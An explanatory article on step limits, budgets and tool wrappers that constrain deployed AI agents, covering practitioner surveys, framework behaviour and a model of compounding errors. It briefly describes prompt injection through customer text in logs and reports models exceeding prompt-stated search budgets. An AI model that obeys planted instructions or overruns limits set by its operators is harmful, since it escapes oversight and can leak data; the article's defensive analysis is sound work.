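# Step limits and tool wrappers for deployed AI agents

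## What the two controls are and how common they are

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and feeds the result back, and the model chooses again, until the task is complete or something stops the run. Companies use agents to prepare insurance paperwork, answer employees' questions, review code and investigate faults in computer systems. An agent with access to live systems can do damage before anyone has read its output, so organisations that deploy one usually restrict it. Two such restrictions are the step limit and the tool wrapper. A step limit is a maximum number of passes through the loop, which limits how long the agent acts unattended. When the agent reaches it, the run stops, pauses or goes to a person. A tool wrapper is a purpose-built function that lets the agent perform a few chosen operations on a system and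 hides the rest.

### An agent at work

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop begins to fail one night, and the shop's monitoring system starts an agent to find out why. The model receives a text containing the alert, an instruction to diagnose the fault and a list of the tools it may use. It responds with a tool call, which is a request to run one of those tools. In this case it requests a function that reports the checkout service's error rates over the last thirty minutes. The model only produces text, so the program around it, called the harness, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model sees next. The result shows that errors jumped at 02:10. One pass through this loop is a step, and it usually consists of one model call and the tool calls requested in it. Other writers call a step a turn, a round or an iteration, and they do not all count it the same way.

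In the second step the model requests the service's logs, which show a long run of refused database connections. In the third it requests recent software releases and finds one from 02:08. In the fourth it reads the release's changes, which cut the number of database connections the service may open from fifty to five. In the fifth it writes up the diagnosis and proposes returning to the previous version. The harness holds the proposal until the engineer on call approves it. This is a checkpoint, a point where a person or a program examines the work before the agent may continue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work across company boundaries, also places approval checkpoints in the harness.

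A limit of three steps would have ended this run after the agent found the release but before it read the contents. A limit of ten would have had no effect. The harness counts the steps, which is a much stronger control than telling the model to be brief. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent framework that research groups can host themselves, reports two attempts to shape tool use by changing the model's instructions. One change encouraged more thorough research and roughly doubled the median number of tool calls per query without changing accuracy. The effect of the other reversed within two runs. The developers then added a counter to the loop with a maximum of 30 tool calls. The highest count on any query fell from 43 to 31, and the scores for how well the sources supported the answers stayed within noise. Engineers also limit tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers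 bill for), time and money. Any enforced limit on a run is called a budget.

In the same example, the wrapper is the function that fetches the logs, which the model calls as a single command. The function uses the hosting platform's application programming interface, or API, the set of commands by which one program operates another. A large platform's API can have hundreds of commands, including some that delete databases. The function takes a service name and a time period, checks that the agent may look at that service, calls the one API command it needs and returns the result. Most agents reach outside systems through functions of some kind, so the term "wrapper" is useful only if it means a function written to offer the agent less than the API offers. Such a wrapper is one way of applying least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the access its task needs.

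The rule is especially useful for agents because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. The logs in the second step may well contain whatever customers typed into the checkout form. Instead of a street address, a customer could have typed an instruction to export the customer table. Models sometimes obey such instructions. If the agent's only tools read logs, error rates and release notes, it has no tool for exporting the table.

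*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a design for agents that maintain server software. In live systems, the agent can read freely, needs approval to make changes and cannot delete anything. Each session has budgets for tool calls, changes, tokens and spending, and an incident goes to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same component. The paper does not show how many companies run their agents similarly.

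### How many steps deployed agents run

The fullest evidence on current practice comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, who collected data between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each. Fourteen teams had an agent in full production and six had one in a pilot. The agents' work ranged from handling insurance claims to diagnosing server incidents. The researchers also ran a 47-question online survey and received 306 valid responses from people who build agents. Their main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip any question, and 60 answered the one about steps.

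Of those 60, 68% said that their agent runs at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. Of all the respondents, 47% reported four steps or fewer, 22% reported five to ten, and 17% reported tens of steps. About 8%, or five systems, ran for hundreds of steps or more, and 7% had no limit. Most of the agents covered in the interviews were also constrained. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a predefined workflow, meaning that developers had fixed the sequence of stages in advance. For example, an agent of this kind that handled server faults would always check error rates, then logs, then releases, whatever the alert.

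It is less clear what respondents counted as a step. In an appendix on terminology, Pan and colleagues define a step only through a diagram that divides a task into subtasks and subtasks into steps. Elsewhere they give model calls and tool use as examples of steps. On that reading, one pass of the loop is two steps, a model call and a tool call, and the five-step run at the online shop becomes nine. But the survey question was "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required", and a cycle most naturally means a whole pass. Ten could therefore mean ten passes or about five. The questionnaire also allowed the "user" to be another piece of software, so "human intervention" is a slightly stronger phrase than the one respondents saw. This probably matters little, since more than nine in ten of the deployed systems serve people.

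The 68% figure does not show how many of the surveyed systems have a step limit. An agent may hand back to a person after four steps because its task needs only four, because its workflow has an approval checkpoint there, or because the harness caps it at four. The survey question about steps does not distinguish between these cases, and a follow-up question on what determines the number listed "preset limits" as just one possible answer, alongside the complexity of the problem and the unpredictability of the agent's planning. In a separate part of the study, on delay, Pan and colleagues report that the teams they interviewed commonly set a maximum number of steps or model calls to keep response times down, and typically choose the number by rule of thumb.

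The sample was also not random. The researchers found interviewees through their own professional networks and at events about agents, and most of the teams were in the Americas. They advertised the survey at Berkeley events, in an online course and on social media, so its respondents probably skew towards people close to that community. Even with a random sample, 60 answers would give the 68% a margin of error of about twelve points in either direction. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of prevalence. The study's timing also matters, because by February 2026 Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, was working on its own for longer.

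Newer surveys cover supervision more than step counts. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and placed each company on a six-level maturity scale. Seven companies had only assistants for tasks such as writing and explaining code. Four had agents that handle a bounded task, such as reviewing a proposed code change or analysing a fault, and one had several agents passing work to each other. In the four companies with bounded agents, people, tests or other safeguards checked the output before it went any further, and no participant described an agent that completed a whole stage of development on its own. These interviews have the same weakness as the earlier ones, because the researchers recruited through professional networks and ended up with mostly large companies whose staff already knew AI well.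 Still, Pan and colleagues found the same pattern of short, reviewable jobs a year earlier.

Two other surveys show how hard it is to measure how common these controls are. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) drew 80 valid responses from builders of software-engineering agents, but they rated statements and practices on five-point scales, so the results are opinions about what works. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in one software organisation, 32 of 33 respondents to one questionnaire said that their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. The question did not establish whether respondents used those abilities, or how closely anyone was watching when they did. The 60 answers from 2025 remain the best available data on how many steps an agent takes alone.

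### Why teams keep runs short

The interviewed teams gave Pan and colleagues three main reasons: the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning, and delay. They also said they deliberately limit steps to keep the agent reliable and to hold down computing time and cost.

Unpredictable planning is the least familiar of these to anyone used to ordinary software. Given the same alert on two nights, a model may start with the logs on one and the releases on the other, and the two runs may end in different places. A team testing such an agent before release cannot list the paths it will take, and every further step multiplies them. Three of the interviewed teams had tried to fit their agents into their existing automated software tests and had not found a way that worked. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers) to test against. If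 testing cannot show in advance that a long run will go well, a team can instead keep the run short enough for a person to check the result, which is broadly what these teams do. For example, one agent for server incidents studies the systems and suggests a remedy, and engineers decide what to carry out.

Delay and cost seem to be weaker reasons, given the study's other numbers. Two thirds of the deployed systems can take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams run agents that can work in the background. Only 15% of the 27 people who answered a question about delay called it a serious obstacle to deployment. Delay is a pressing problem for teams that build voice agents, because callers hear silence during every extra model call. Teams that use the most expensive models told the interviewers that running them costs next to nothing compared with the doctors and senior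 engineers whose time they save. Similarly, in LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, an industry survey of more than 1,300 professionals, 32% named quality as a top barrier to production, while concern about cost had fallen. LangChain sells tools for building agents, but it has little to gain from this particular result.

That leaves reliability as the most likely main motive, and one more finding seems to support it. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, for a total of 89 answers, the step counts shifted upwards, with more systems running tens of steps or having no limit. They conclude that teams deliberately tighten the limits for production. That may well be right, but the survey did not follow any system from prototype to release. Teams may find it easier to get short-task agents into production while long-running ones stay in the laboratory, which would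 produce the same shift without anyone lowering a limit.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who build agent products at IBM. Nineteen said that agents increase the risk of inaccurate output, because errors compound when the model acts over many turns. Seven had added a step where a person confirms or revises the agent's actions. For example, one developer's agent asks before it runs a function that deletes a policy. Three described timeouts, including one that stops the agent after too many iterations and another that treats a slow tool as if it had not responded. One developer added human checks partway through long tasks for a reason that had little to do with danger. The developer explained that users would otherwise wait an hour before seeing any result, and by then the agent might have gone far down the wrong path.

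In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, 45% of respondents cited difficulty defining when an agent may act alone and when it needs approval as an obstacle to wider use.

### What agents may touch

There is much less evidence on wrappers than on steps. Pan and colleagues recorded four ways the interviewed teams restrict what an agent can do to their systems. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. Three used sandboxes, where an agent's actions cannot reach live systems. One built wrapper APIs that its agent uses in place of the underlying interfaces, which are hidden from it. One gave its agent the same access rights as the user it serves.

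This team's case shows why a company might want a wrapper, since the agent can do useful work on production systems without ever handling the interfaces that operate them. One team is not enough to show that wrappers are widespread, but the count is probably too low. The interviews were open conversations over eleven topics, and other teams may have had wrappers without mentioning them. The categories also overlap, because a simple way to give an agent read-only access is to write functions that only read, and those are effectively wrappers. There is certainly a need for them, since 69% of the 29 survey respondents who described their data said that their agents retrieve confidential or sensitive material. Even so, practitioners ranked security below getting the output right. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the setting, since about half of the systems serve a company's own employees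 and many work under human supervision.

The IBM interviews add some support. Eight of the 35 developers had limited which tools their agent could reach or how it could use them, and one stressed that each tool had a narrow, unambiguous purpose. Nine controlled access to data and tools. One of these agents may query a confidential sales database and search the web, but may not combine the two in a way that would leak the sales data. The most common restriction, used by 15 developers, was to fix some of the agent's actions or outputs in advance, which is consistent with the predefined workflows in 16 of the 20 cases above. These figures don't show how many of the tools were wrappers in the strict sense.

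These counts also don't measure how often developers use each control, because Lee and colleagues had each developer choose one risk that their team had tried to reduce, then map its causes, its consequences and the controls against it. A developer who chose data leaks had little reason to mention a step limit, so the count of three timeouts among 35 people is a minimum. All the developers came from one company, and all had experience dealing with such risks, so they are presumably more careful than most.

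The interviews mainly help explain why developers would want a control in code. Many had written their agents' rules into the prompt, the instructions the model receives, and eight worried that the agent would break them. One concluded that such constraints "are not really constraints". Seventeen complained that the available controls were inconsistent, often because a second language model did the checking and could also be wrong. Neither a counter in the harness nor a wrapper that compares an argument with a list has this problem.

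Both controls have drawbacks, however. Twelve of the 35 developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering work that controls require, which continues after release because the risks keep changing. One developer said, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Another had replaced a keyword search with an agent that composes its own queries to the company's ticket system. The agent could handle questions that the old search could not, but it behaved inconsistently, and the developer's team now runs its agent as a predefined workflow.

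## How a step limit works

The harness enforces a step limit with a counter that it keeps for the length of the run. In simplified code, the loop looks like this:

```
messages = [instructions, task]
steps = 0
while true:
    if steps == MAX_STEPS:
        return end_run(messages)     # limit reached
    reply = call_model(messages)
    steps = steps + 1
    add reply to messages
    if reply has no tool calls:
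        return reply                 # agent has finished
    for each call in reply:
        add run_tool(call) to messages
```

The list called `messages` holds everything the model will see. At the top of each pass, the harness compares the step counter with the maximum. If any steps remain, it calls the model, adds one to the counter and stores the reply. A reply without tool calls is the final answer and ends the run. If the reply has tool calls, the harness runs the tools and begins the next pass. The counter is outside the messages, so the model can't change it.

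OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, uses nearly the same order, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. The developer sets a maximum called `max_turns`, and a run that exceeds it ends in an error. If the model hands the task to another agent, the loop continues with the new agent.

Because the check comes before the model call, the harness still runs the tools requested in the last permitted reply, but the model never sees the results. The agent that investigated the checkout page needed five steps and used the fifth to write up its diagnosis. With a limit of four, it would have read the faulty release and stopped without reporting it. A limit therefore has to leave a step for the final answer.

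Pydantic's *Agents*, a guide to the Python framework Pydantic AI, demonstrates the limit on an agent built to loop. The model has instructions to call a certain tool after every response, and the tool always returns a message to try again. With a limit of three model requests, the harness raises an error instead of sending a fourth.

### What the counter counts

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, treats an agent as a graph. Each node is a function, and the connections between nodes determine which runs next. LangChain's *Graph API overview* defines LangGraph's step limit in super-steps, which are rounds in which all the nodes that are ready run together. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step. A simple agent has one node that calls the model and another that runs the tools. These run in sequence, so each pass through the loop uses two super-steps.

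This confused one developer, nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, whose agent had made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls in a run that finished under a limit of 50. Another member of LangChain's forum explained that the model had often requested several tools at once, and that all the tools from one reply run in a single super-step. For an agent with no extra nodes, that member's formula for the super-steps *S* in a run with *N* model calls is

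*S* = 1 + *N* + (*N* − 1) = 2*N*

The run uses one super-step to start, one for each of its *N* model calls, and one for each of the *N* − 1 rounds of tool calls, since the last reply requests no tools. With 17 model calls, the total is 34 super-steps. The same run is 17, 34 or 60 steps long, depending on the unit.

The effect of a limit of 20 depends on what the harness counts. If it counts model calls, the run finishes with three calls left. If it counts super-steps, the run stops after ten model calls. If it counts tool calls, the run stops after about five of its 16 rounds of tool calls.

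The figure of 34 is only an estimate. Developers can attach extra functions to an agent, such as one that shortens the conversation before each model call, and some of these add a super-step to every pass. The forum member believed that nirgi's agent had two such functions. The full formula would then give 52 super-steps, and the limit of 50 should have stopped the run, so either the formula or the description of the agent is slightly wrong.

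### Defaults in common frameworks

The main limits differ in both their unit and their default, as the frameworks' documentation described them in late 2026.

| Framework | What the limit counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns, or passes through the loop | None given in the guide | An error, or a set answer if the developer supplies one |
| LangGraph (JavaScript version) | Super-steps | 25 | An error |
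| Pydantic AI | Model responses added to the run's history | 50 | An error |
| LangChain's optional call limits | Model calls or tool calls, per run or per conversation | The developer chooses | An error or an early finish; for tools, also a blocked call |

LangGraph's default of 25 super-steps allows a simple agent about 12 model calls. That is about a quarter of what Pydantic AI's default allows, although LangGraph's number is half as large. nirgi's run would finish under Pydantic AI's default and fail under LangGraph's.

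A count of model responses can also be lower than the number of requests the provider receives. Pydantic's count excludes network retries and attempts with a model that the harness then abandoned for another. Pydantic has a separate limit on tool calls, which is off by default and counts only successful calls. An agent that keeps calling a broken tool never reaches that limit, so the limit on responses has to stop it.

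LangGraph's error often means that the graph contains a loop with no exit. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives the example of two nodes that each lead to the other. A complex graph can also reach the default limit while working properly. LangChain suggests raising the limit in that case, and its sample code sets it to 1,000. A higher limit only lets an endless loop run longer, so it makes sense to look for a loop first.

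The limit in force after deployment may also differ from the one set in the code. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reported that a limit of 100 worked locally, but the deployed agent still stopped at the default of 25. Setting the default through the server's configuration did not help either. Someone will notice when an agent stops too early, as this one did, but a limit that is too high could go unnoticed until an agent loops. A team can check the limit by deploying an agent that never finishes, like Pydantic's, and seeing where it stops.

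### What happens at the limit

When an agent reaches its step limit, the run can end in an error, a forced answer, a pause or a handover to a person. None of these reverses actions the agent has already taken, such as issuing a refund. They differ in how much of the agent's work is kept and whether anyone finds out about the refund.

Ending a run with an error is the simplest option, but it can lose the most work. When LangGraph raises its error, the program that started the agent receives no result. The forum member who answered nirgi described two ways to keep the partial work: the program can receive the agent's state after every super-step and keep the latest copy, or LangGraph can save the state to storage during the run. Neither recovers a final answer in a fixed format, because the agent produces that only in its last turn. OpenAI lets the developer replace the error with a prepared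 message, such as one asking the user to narrow the request. This is more helpful to the user than a crash, but the message was written before the run, so it contains nothing about the refund.

To force an answer, the harness can switch the tools off for the last permitted model call, so that the model can only write text. TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)*, part of the documentation for a set of open-source web libraries, does this in a few lines of code. The model can then describe what it found and what it changed. The danger is that it may write a confident answer from half the evidence, and a reader has no way to tell unless the harness marks the answer as cut short. An older LangGraph method, in LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, lets the graph check how many steps remain and return its state before the error. (Showing that number to the model is a different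 technique, which can change how it works through the whole task.)

LangChain also offers a limit on tool calls that, by default, doesn't end the run. The harness blocks each call over the limit and sends the model an error message, and the run continues until the model ends it. This limit is useful when one tool is expensive and the others are not. It doesn't limit the length of the run, so it needs to be paired with a limit on model calls.

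When a run pauses, the harness saves its state so that the run can continue later. A LangGraph agent that stopped at 50 super-steps can then resume from the same point with a limit of 200. The developer-site version of OpenAI's *Running agents* treats reaching a turn limit as a failure and a request for human approval as an expected pause. After the approval, the same run continues from its saved state and keeps its turn count. If the count reset each time, an agent that asked for approval often enough would never reach its limit.

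At a handover, the agent pauses and a person decides what happens next. That person can finish or reverse a half-made change, but only if the handover includes a record of the agent's changes. A summary written by the model may omit a change. The harness's log is a better record because the harness ran every tool call.

### Stopping between two writes

A step limit is fairly harmless for an agent that only reads data, since the worst outcome is an unfinished answer. But an agent that changes data may need several actions to complete one change, and it can reach the limit partway through.

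Suppose an agent has to move 20 jackets from warehouse A, which has 100, to warehouse B, which has 50. It subtracts 20 from A's stock in one step, but reaches its step limit before it can add 20 to B's in the next. Neither action was wrong, but because the agent completed only the first, the records now show 80 jackets in A and 50 in B. The shop will turn away customers because 20 jackets it still has are missing from the records.

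The neatest solution is to give the agent one tool that makes the whole transfer as a database transaction, an operation that applies all of its changes or none. The step limit can then stop the agent before or after the transfer, but not partway through. Transactions usually work only within one database, so an agent that refunds a card through a payment company and then cancels the order in the shop's own system cannot do both in one transaction.

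A limit on tool calls can split a transfer too, if the model requests both halves in one reply. Pydantic AI checks the limit before running any of the calls, and runs none if the batch would exceed it. LangChain's default is to block the calls over the limit and let others continue, so one half of the transfer could run without the other. The model still receives the error and can try to fix the transfer if it has a step left.

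Saved state lets the agent finish the job later, but resuming can repeat work the agent has already done. LangChain saves checkpoints only between super-steps, so a node interrupted partway through starts again from the beginning. (These checkpoints are copies of the agent's state, unlike the checkpoints at which someone examines the work.) In the warehouse, an interruption just after the subtraction could make the agent subtract again, leaving A with 60 jackets on record.

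LangChain therefore advises developers to make operations idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting A's stock to 80 is idempotent, while subtracting 20 is not. But setting the number would erase any sale made in the meantime. Sending a unique transfer number with the subtraction is safer, because the stock system can then recognise a repeated request and ignore it. LangGraph can also store the result of a resource-intensive or irreversible operation and reuse it when the node runs again.

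Starting again from the original request is riskier still. Pydantic's *Spend*, a guide to spending limits, warns that a refusal can come after tools have acted, and a fresh start would then repeat their effects. It recommends giving the new run the saved messages and no new prompt, so that the model continues from the refused request.

If nobody is going to resume the run, the remaining option is to reverse the first change. That is easy for a stock count but impossible for a sent email. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for rating how well developers have built an agent, also accepts a design that holds an action's effect until a person confirms it. The email, for example, would stay in a drafts folder until someone approved it.

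### Limits on time, tokens and money

A step may take a second and use a few hundred tokens, or it may take ten minutes and involve reading a whole code base. Harnesses therefore often combine the step limit with other budgets.

A time limit is the most direct way to keep a user from waiting too long. The forum member who helped nirgi wrote one that ends the run after 30 seconds. It checks the clock before each model call, so it cannot interrupt a tool that has stopped responding. Interrupting the tool requires a separate timeout, which OpenAI's toolkit also supports.

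Token limits usually take effect late, because the provider reports how many tokens a response used only after producing it. In one of Pydantic's examples, the limit is 10 output tokens, and the harness raises an error after receiving a 32-token response. Pydantic can optionally count input tokens before sending a request, though this adds some delay. It can also limit the input of a single request, which catches an agent whose list of messages has grown very long, even if the run has taken few steps.

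A spending limit can cover more than one run. Pydantic's spending guide combines limits of $5 per run, $100 a day for the whole deployment, $2,000 a month and $10 a day per customer. The harness adds up the price of every response and refuses the next request once a budget is spent. Spending can still go somewhat over budget because the request that exceeds the limit completes, and several agents can pass the check at the same moment. Pydantic describes the feature as a brake on runaway loops and recommends using the provider's bill for accounting. The provider's usage figures arrive too late to stop a loop in progress.

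The harness can also check for repeated calls. It compares the name and arguments of each tool call with those of recent calls, and stops the run after, say, three identical calls. This can end a simple loop after three steps, when a step limit might let it run for 50. The check misses an agent that rephrases the same search each time, and it can wrongly stop one that checks every minute whether a job has finished.

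### What the counter misses

A counter covers one run of one loop, and an agent can do a lot of work outside it. The most common case is probably an agent that starts other agents. If the main agent may take 20 steps, and in each it starts a sub-agent with its own limit of 20, the total can reach 420 steps without any counter passing its maximum. If it starts several sub-agents in each step, the total can be higher. Pydantic AI lets a developer pass the main agent's usage record to the sub-agent, which then continues the count, but the developer has to remember to do this.

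Automatic restarts also reset the count. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, for example, adds automatic retries to the parts of an agent, which is sensible when a network connection fails. But if the supervising software also retries after a "limit reached" error, the agent starts again with its count at zero. Excluding that error from retries prevents this. Another remedy is to keep the count across runs, as LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* can do for a whole conversation.

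Pydantic's method for resuming after a spending refusal resets the count of model responses. It starts a new run from the saved messages, and in Pydantic AI, a run that receives only messages starts that count from zero. The day's spending total carries over because the harness stores it separately.

A similar problem arises when several copies of an agent work through the same queue. If each copy keeps its own count of the day's spending, each can spend the full $100. A shared counter prevents this, and it also keeps the total when a server replaces one of the copies.

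Finally, a step limit doesn't stop a long job that a single call has started. For example, an agent might run a script that rewrites every order in a database. The tool returns a job number immediately, the counter goes up by one, and the script runs for three hours. If the agent reaches its limit in the meantime, the harness stops the agent, but the script continues. Such a job needs its own time limit, and the harness needs to keep the job number so it can cancel the job.

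### Why the harness has to enforce the limit

A developer could instead write the limit into the prompt. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested how well models keep to a budget stated that way. They asked models 500 questions about names and terms from real chat logs, and the models could answer each one from memory or search the web. The prompt gave a total budget of $10,000, the price of a search, and the number of searches made and remaining. At $50 a search, for example, a model could afford to search for 200 of the 500 questions. The harness recorded what the models did but did not enforce the budget.

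Most models searched less as the price rose, but they consistently went over budget, so they must have kept searching after the prompt showed that no searches remained. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the budget, while Gemma3-27B and another Qwen model often exceeded it even at prices above $50. In a second version, the prompt left out the number of searches remaining, so the models had to work it out from the price and the searches already made, and all of them failed to control their searching.

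The only models named in the findings on overspending are open ones with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may do better. The set-up also made saving hard, because the model considered one question at a time and a search may well have looked worthwhile for that question. Still, a limit is there for runs in which the model does something unexpected, which is when an instruction is least likely to work. MuninAI's developers also settled on a limit when changes to their prompt failed and a counter worked.

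However, a counter limits the number of calls without selecting the useful ones. If the harness allows 200 searches, the model's first 200 search calls go through, and Wu and colleagues found that these improved answers less than the best 200 would have. When the researchers made GPT-OSS-120B search for every question, 32% of the answers that had been good without a search became worse. For example, its answer about "Sky Blue" correctly described a colour before the search, but described Coventry City Football Club afterwards.

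The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed help with a question. They gave the limited searches to the questions with the highest predicted need. With enough searches for 40% of the questions, Gemma's accuracy score rose from 0.67 to 0.71, while GPT-OSS-120B's stayed at 0.72. A harness with such a classifier could enforce a search limit and also direct the allowed searches to the questions most likely to need them. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that use a model through an API do not have.

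Some developers now treat an enforced limit as a basic safety requirement. AgentStripes, by Naik and colleagues at the Indian company Algen.AI, rates released agents from level 0 to level 7. One of its 40 criteria is that a run cannot continue without limit in steps, time or spending. Naik and colleagues class this criterion as high severity, and an agent must score at least 2 out of 3 on it to reach level 2. A limit scores at most 1 if it exists only in the prompt, or if the framework offers it but the developer has not switched it on. From level 3 upwards, the developer must also show the limit working in actual runs. Naik and colleagues set these thresholds by their own judgement and have not yet tested whether agents at higher levels are safer.

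## Why errors accumulate over a long run

An agent can make a mistake at any step, so a longer run gives it more chances to make one, and later steps build on earlier mistakes. The agent that investigated the checkout page could misread the error rates in its first step, fetch logs for the wrong hour in its second, and end up blaming an unrelated release. How much a step limit helps depends on how often this happens, whether the agent repairs its mistakes, and how soon someone else checks its work.

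### A simple model

Suppose that each step goes right with probability *p*, regardless of the steps before it, and that nobody can repair a wrong step. A run of *n* steps succeeds only if every step goes right, which happens with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore completes a 100-step run successfully only about 37% of the time.

| Steps in the run | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 |
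|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 61% |
| Half-life | 14 steps | 69 steps | 693 steps |

The half-life is the run length at which the chance of success has fallen to one half. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

At *p* = 0.99, the agent's chance of success falls to 50% after about 69 steps (−0.693 divided by −0.01005). For a 90% chance of success, the same agent can take only about ten steps. Most of the deployed agents in the 2025 survey stayed within that length.

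*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of job an agent can finish. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a test of single questions, but it halves the error rate and so doubles the half-life, from 69 steps to 138.

### What a checkpoint adds

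An agent with *p* = 0.98 succeeds at an unchecked 50-step task with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If a reviewer looks only at the finished work and orders a complete rerun whenever it is wrong, the task takes an average of about 2.7 runs (1/0.364), or 137 steps and nearly three reviews.

An error spoils at most ten steps of work if a reviewer who never makes a mistake checks the work after every ten steps and sends each bad segment back. A segment succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so it takes 1.22 attempts on average. The five segments together take an average of 61 steps and about six reviews, even though the agent makes errors at the same rate as before.

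In general, a task of *n* steps with a perfect review after every *k* steps takes *n*/*p*ᵏ steps on average, and the number of reviews is that total divided by *k*. For the 50-step task:

| Review after every | Average steps | Average reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 55 | 11.1 |
| 10 steps | 61 | 6.1 |
| 25 steps | 83 | 3.3 |
| 50 steps | 137 | 2.7 |

Compared with a single review at the end, reviewing every ten steps saves 76 steps but requires 3.4 more reviews. This is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 22 steps of the agent's work. An automated test usually does, but an hour of a senior engineer's time may well cost more. On longer tasks, checkpoints can also reduce the number of reviews. A 100-step task reviewed only at the end takes 754 steps and 7.5 reviews on average, because most complete runs fail. Adding a review halfway through cuts this to 275 steps and 5.5 reviews.

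Suppose reviewers miss some errors and approve a fifth of the bad segments. Of all ten-step attempts, 81.7% are good and approved, and another 3.7% are bad but approved. An approved segment is therefore right 95.7% of the time, and all five are right only 80% of the time. A single final review with the same miss rate would do slightly worse, at 74%. The remaining errors are also awkward because someone has already approved them. How well people actually review an agent's work depends heavily on what they have to approve.

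A step limit does none of this without a review. If the harness stops the agent after ten steps and then lets it continue from where it was, the chance of finishing the 50-step task correctly is still 36%. The limit doesn't raise *p*. It only restricts how many steps the agent can take after an error before someone can catch it.

The placement of checkpoints also matters, because some steps are much riskier than others. Suppose that 45 of the 50 steps are routine, with a success rate of 99.9%, while five are difficult judgements with a success rate of 90%. The whole run succeeds 56% of the time. If a perfect reviewer checks only the five difficult steps, this rises to 96% and takes between five and six reviews on average. Reviewing only every tenth step would catch almost no errors if the difficult steps fell in between. In the shop example, the diagnosis is worth checking, and perhaps the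 choice of release, but the request for error rates hardly needs it.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Under the simple model, a mistake in step 5 has no effect on the accuracy of step 6. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy must have averaged about 95% or less per turn, well below where it began, and the researchers found that accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

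The two likely explanations were that the growing length of the text confused the models and that their own earlier mistakes influenced them. To separate these, the researchers rewrote the history of the run so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an entirely correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at that point, so length alone did them little harm. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even for the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

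Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. With this "thinking" on, Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without thinking, removing earlier turns from the text helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

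If a reviewer rejects a segment, the harness can retry by adding the rejection to the messages and letting the agent continue, or by restoring the messages to their state at the last good checkpoint. Restoring them removes the bad examples, but it also removes the information about what went wrong, so a short note from the reviewer is probably worth adding.

The experiment is very different from most office work. Each turn had one correct answer, and the scoring gave no credit for noticing and correcting an error. Sinha and colleagues did find self-conditioning in three more realistic benchmarks, including one where agents shop on a simulated website. But the models date from 2025, and the results for thinking models suggest that self-conditioning matters less now than it did for earlier models.

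Thinking also let models do more in a single turn. The researchers measured how many additions each model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, managed no more than six. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 additions. A harness would count all 2,176 additions as one step because they happened in one model call.

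### Repairing errors along the way

The simple model also assumes that every error is fatal. In practice, an agent that writes faulty code often sees a test fail and fixes the fault in the next step. If the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, the harmful error rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). At *p* = 0.98, an agent that repairs half of its errors completes the 50-step task 61% of the time instead of 36%. (This leaves out the extra steps that the repairs take, which a tight step limit may not allow.)

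Agents' ability to repair their own mistakes seems to account for a good part of recent progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the evaluation non-profit METR introduced its measure of how long a task agents can handle, attributes the improvement mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it, though. It gets an error message when a program crashes, but if it emails the wrong customer, it gets no sign of the mistake until the customer replies.

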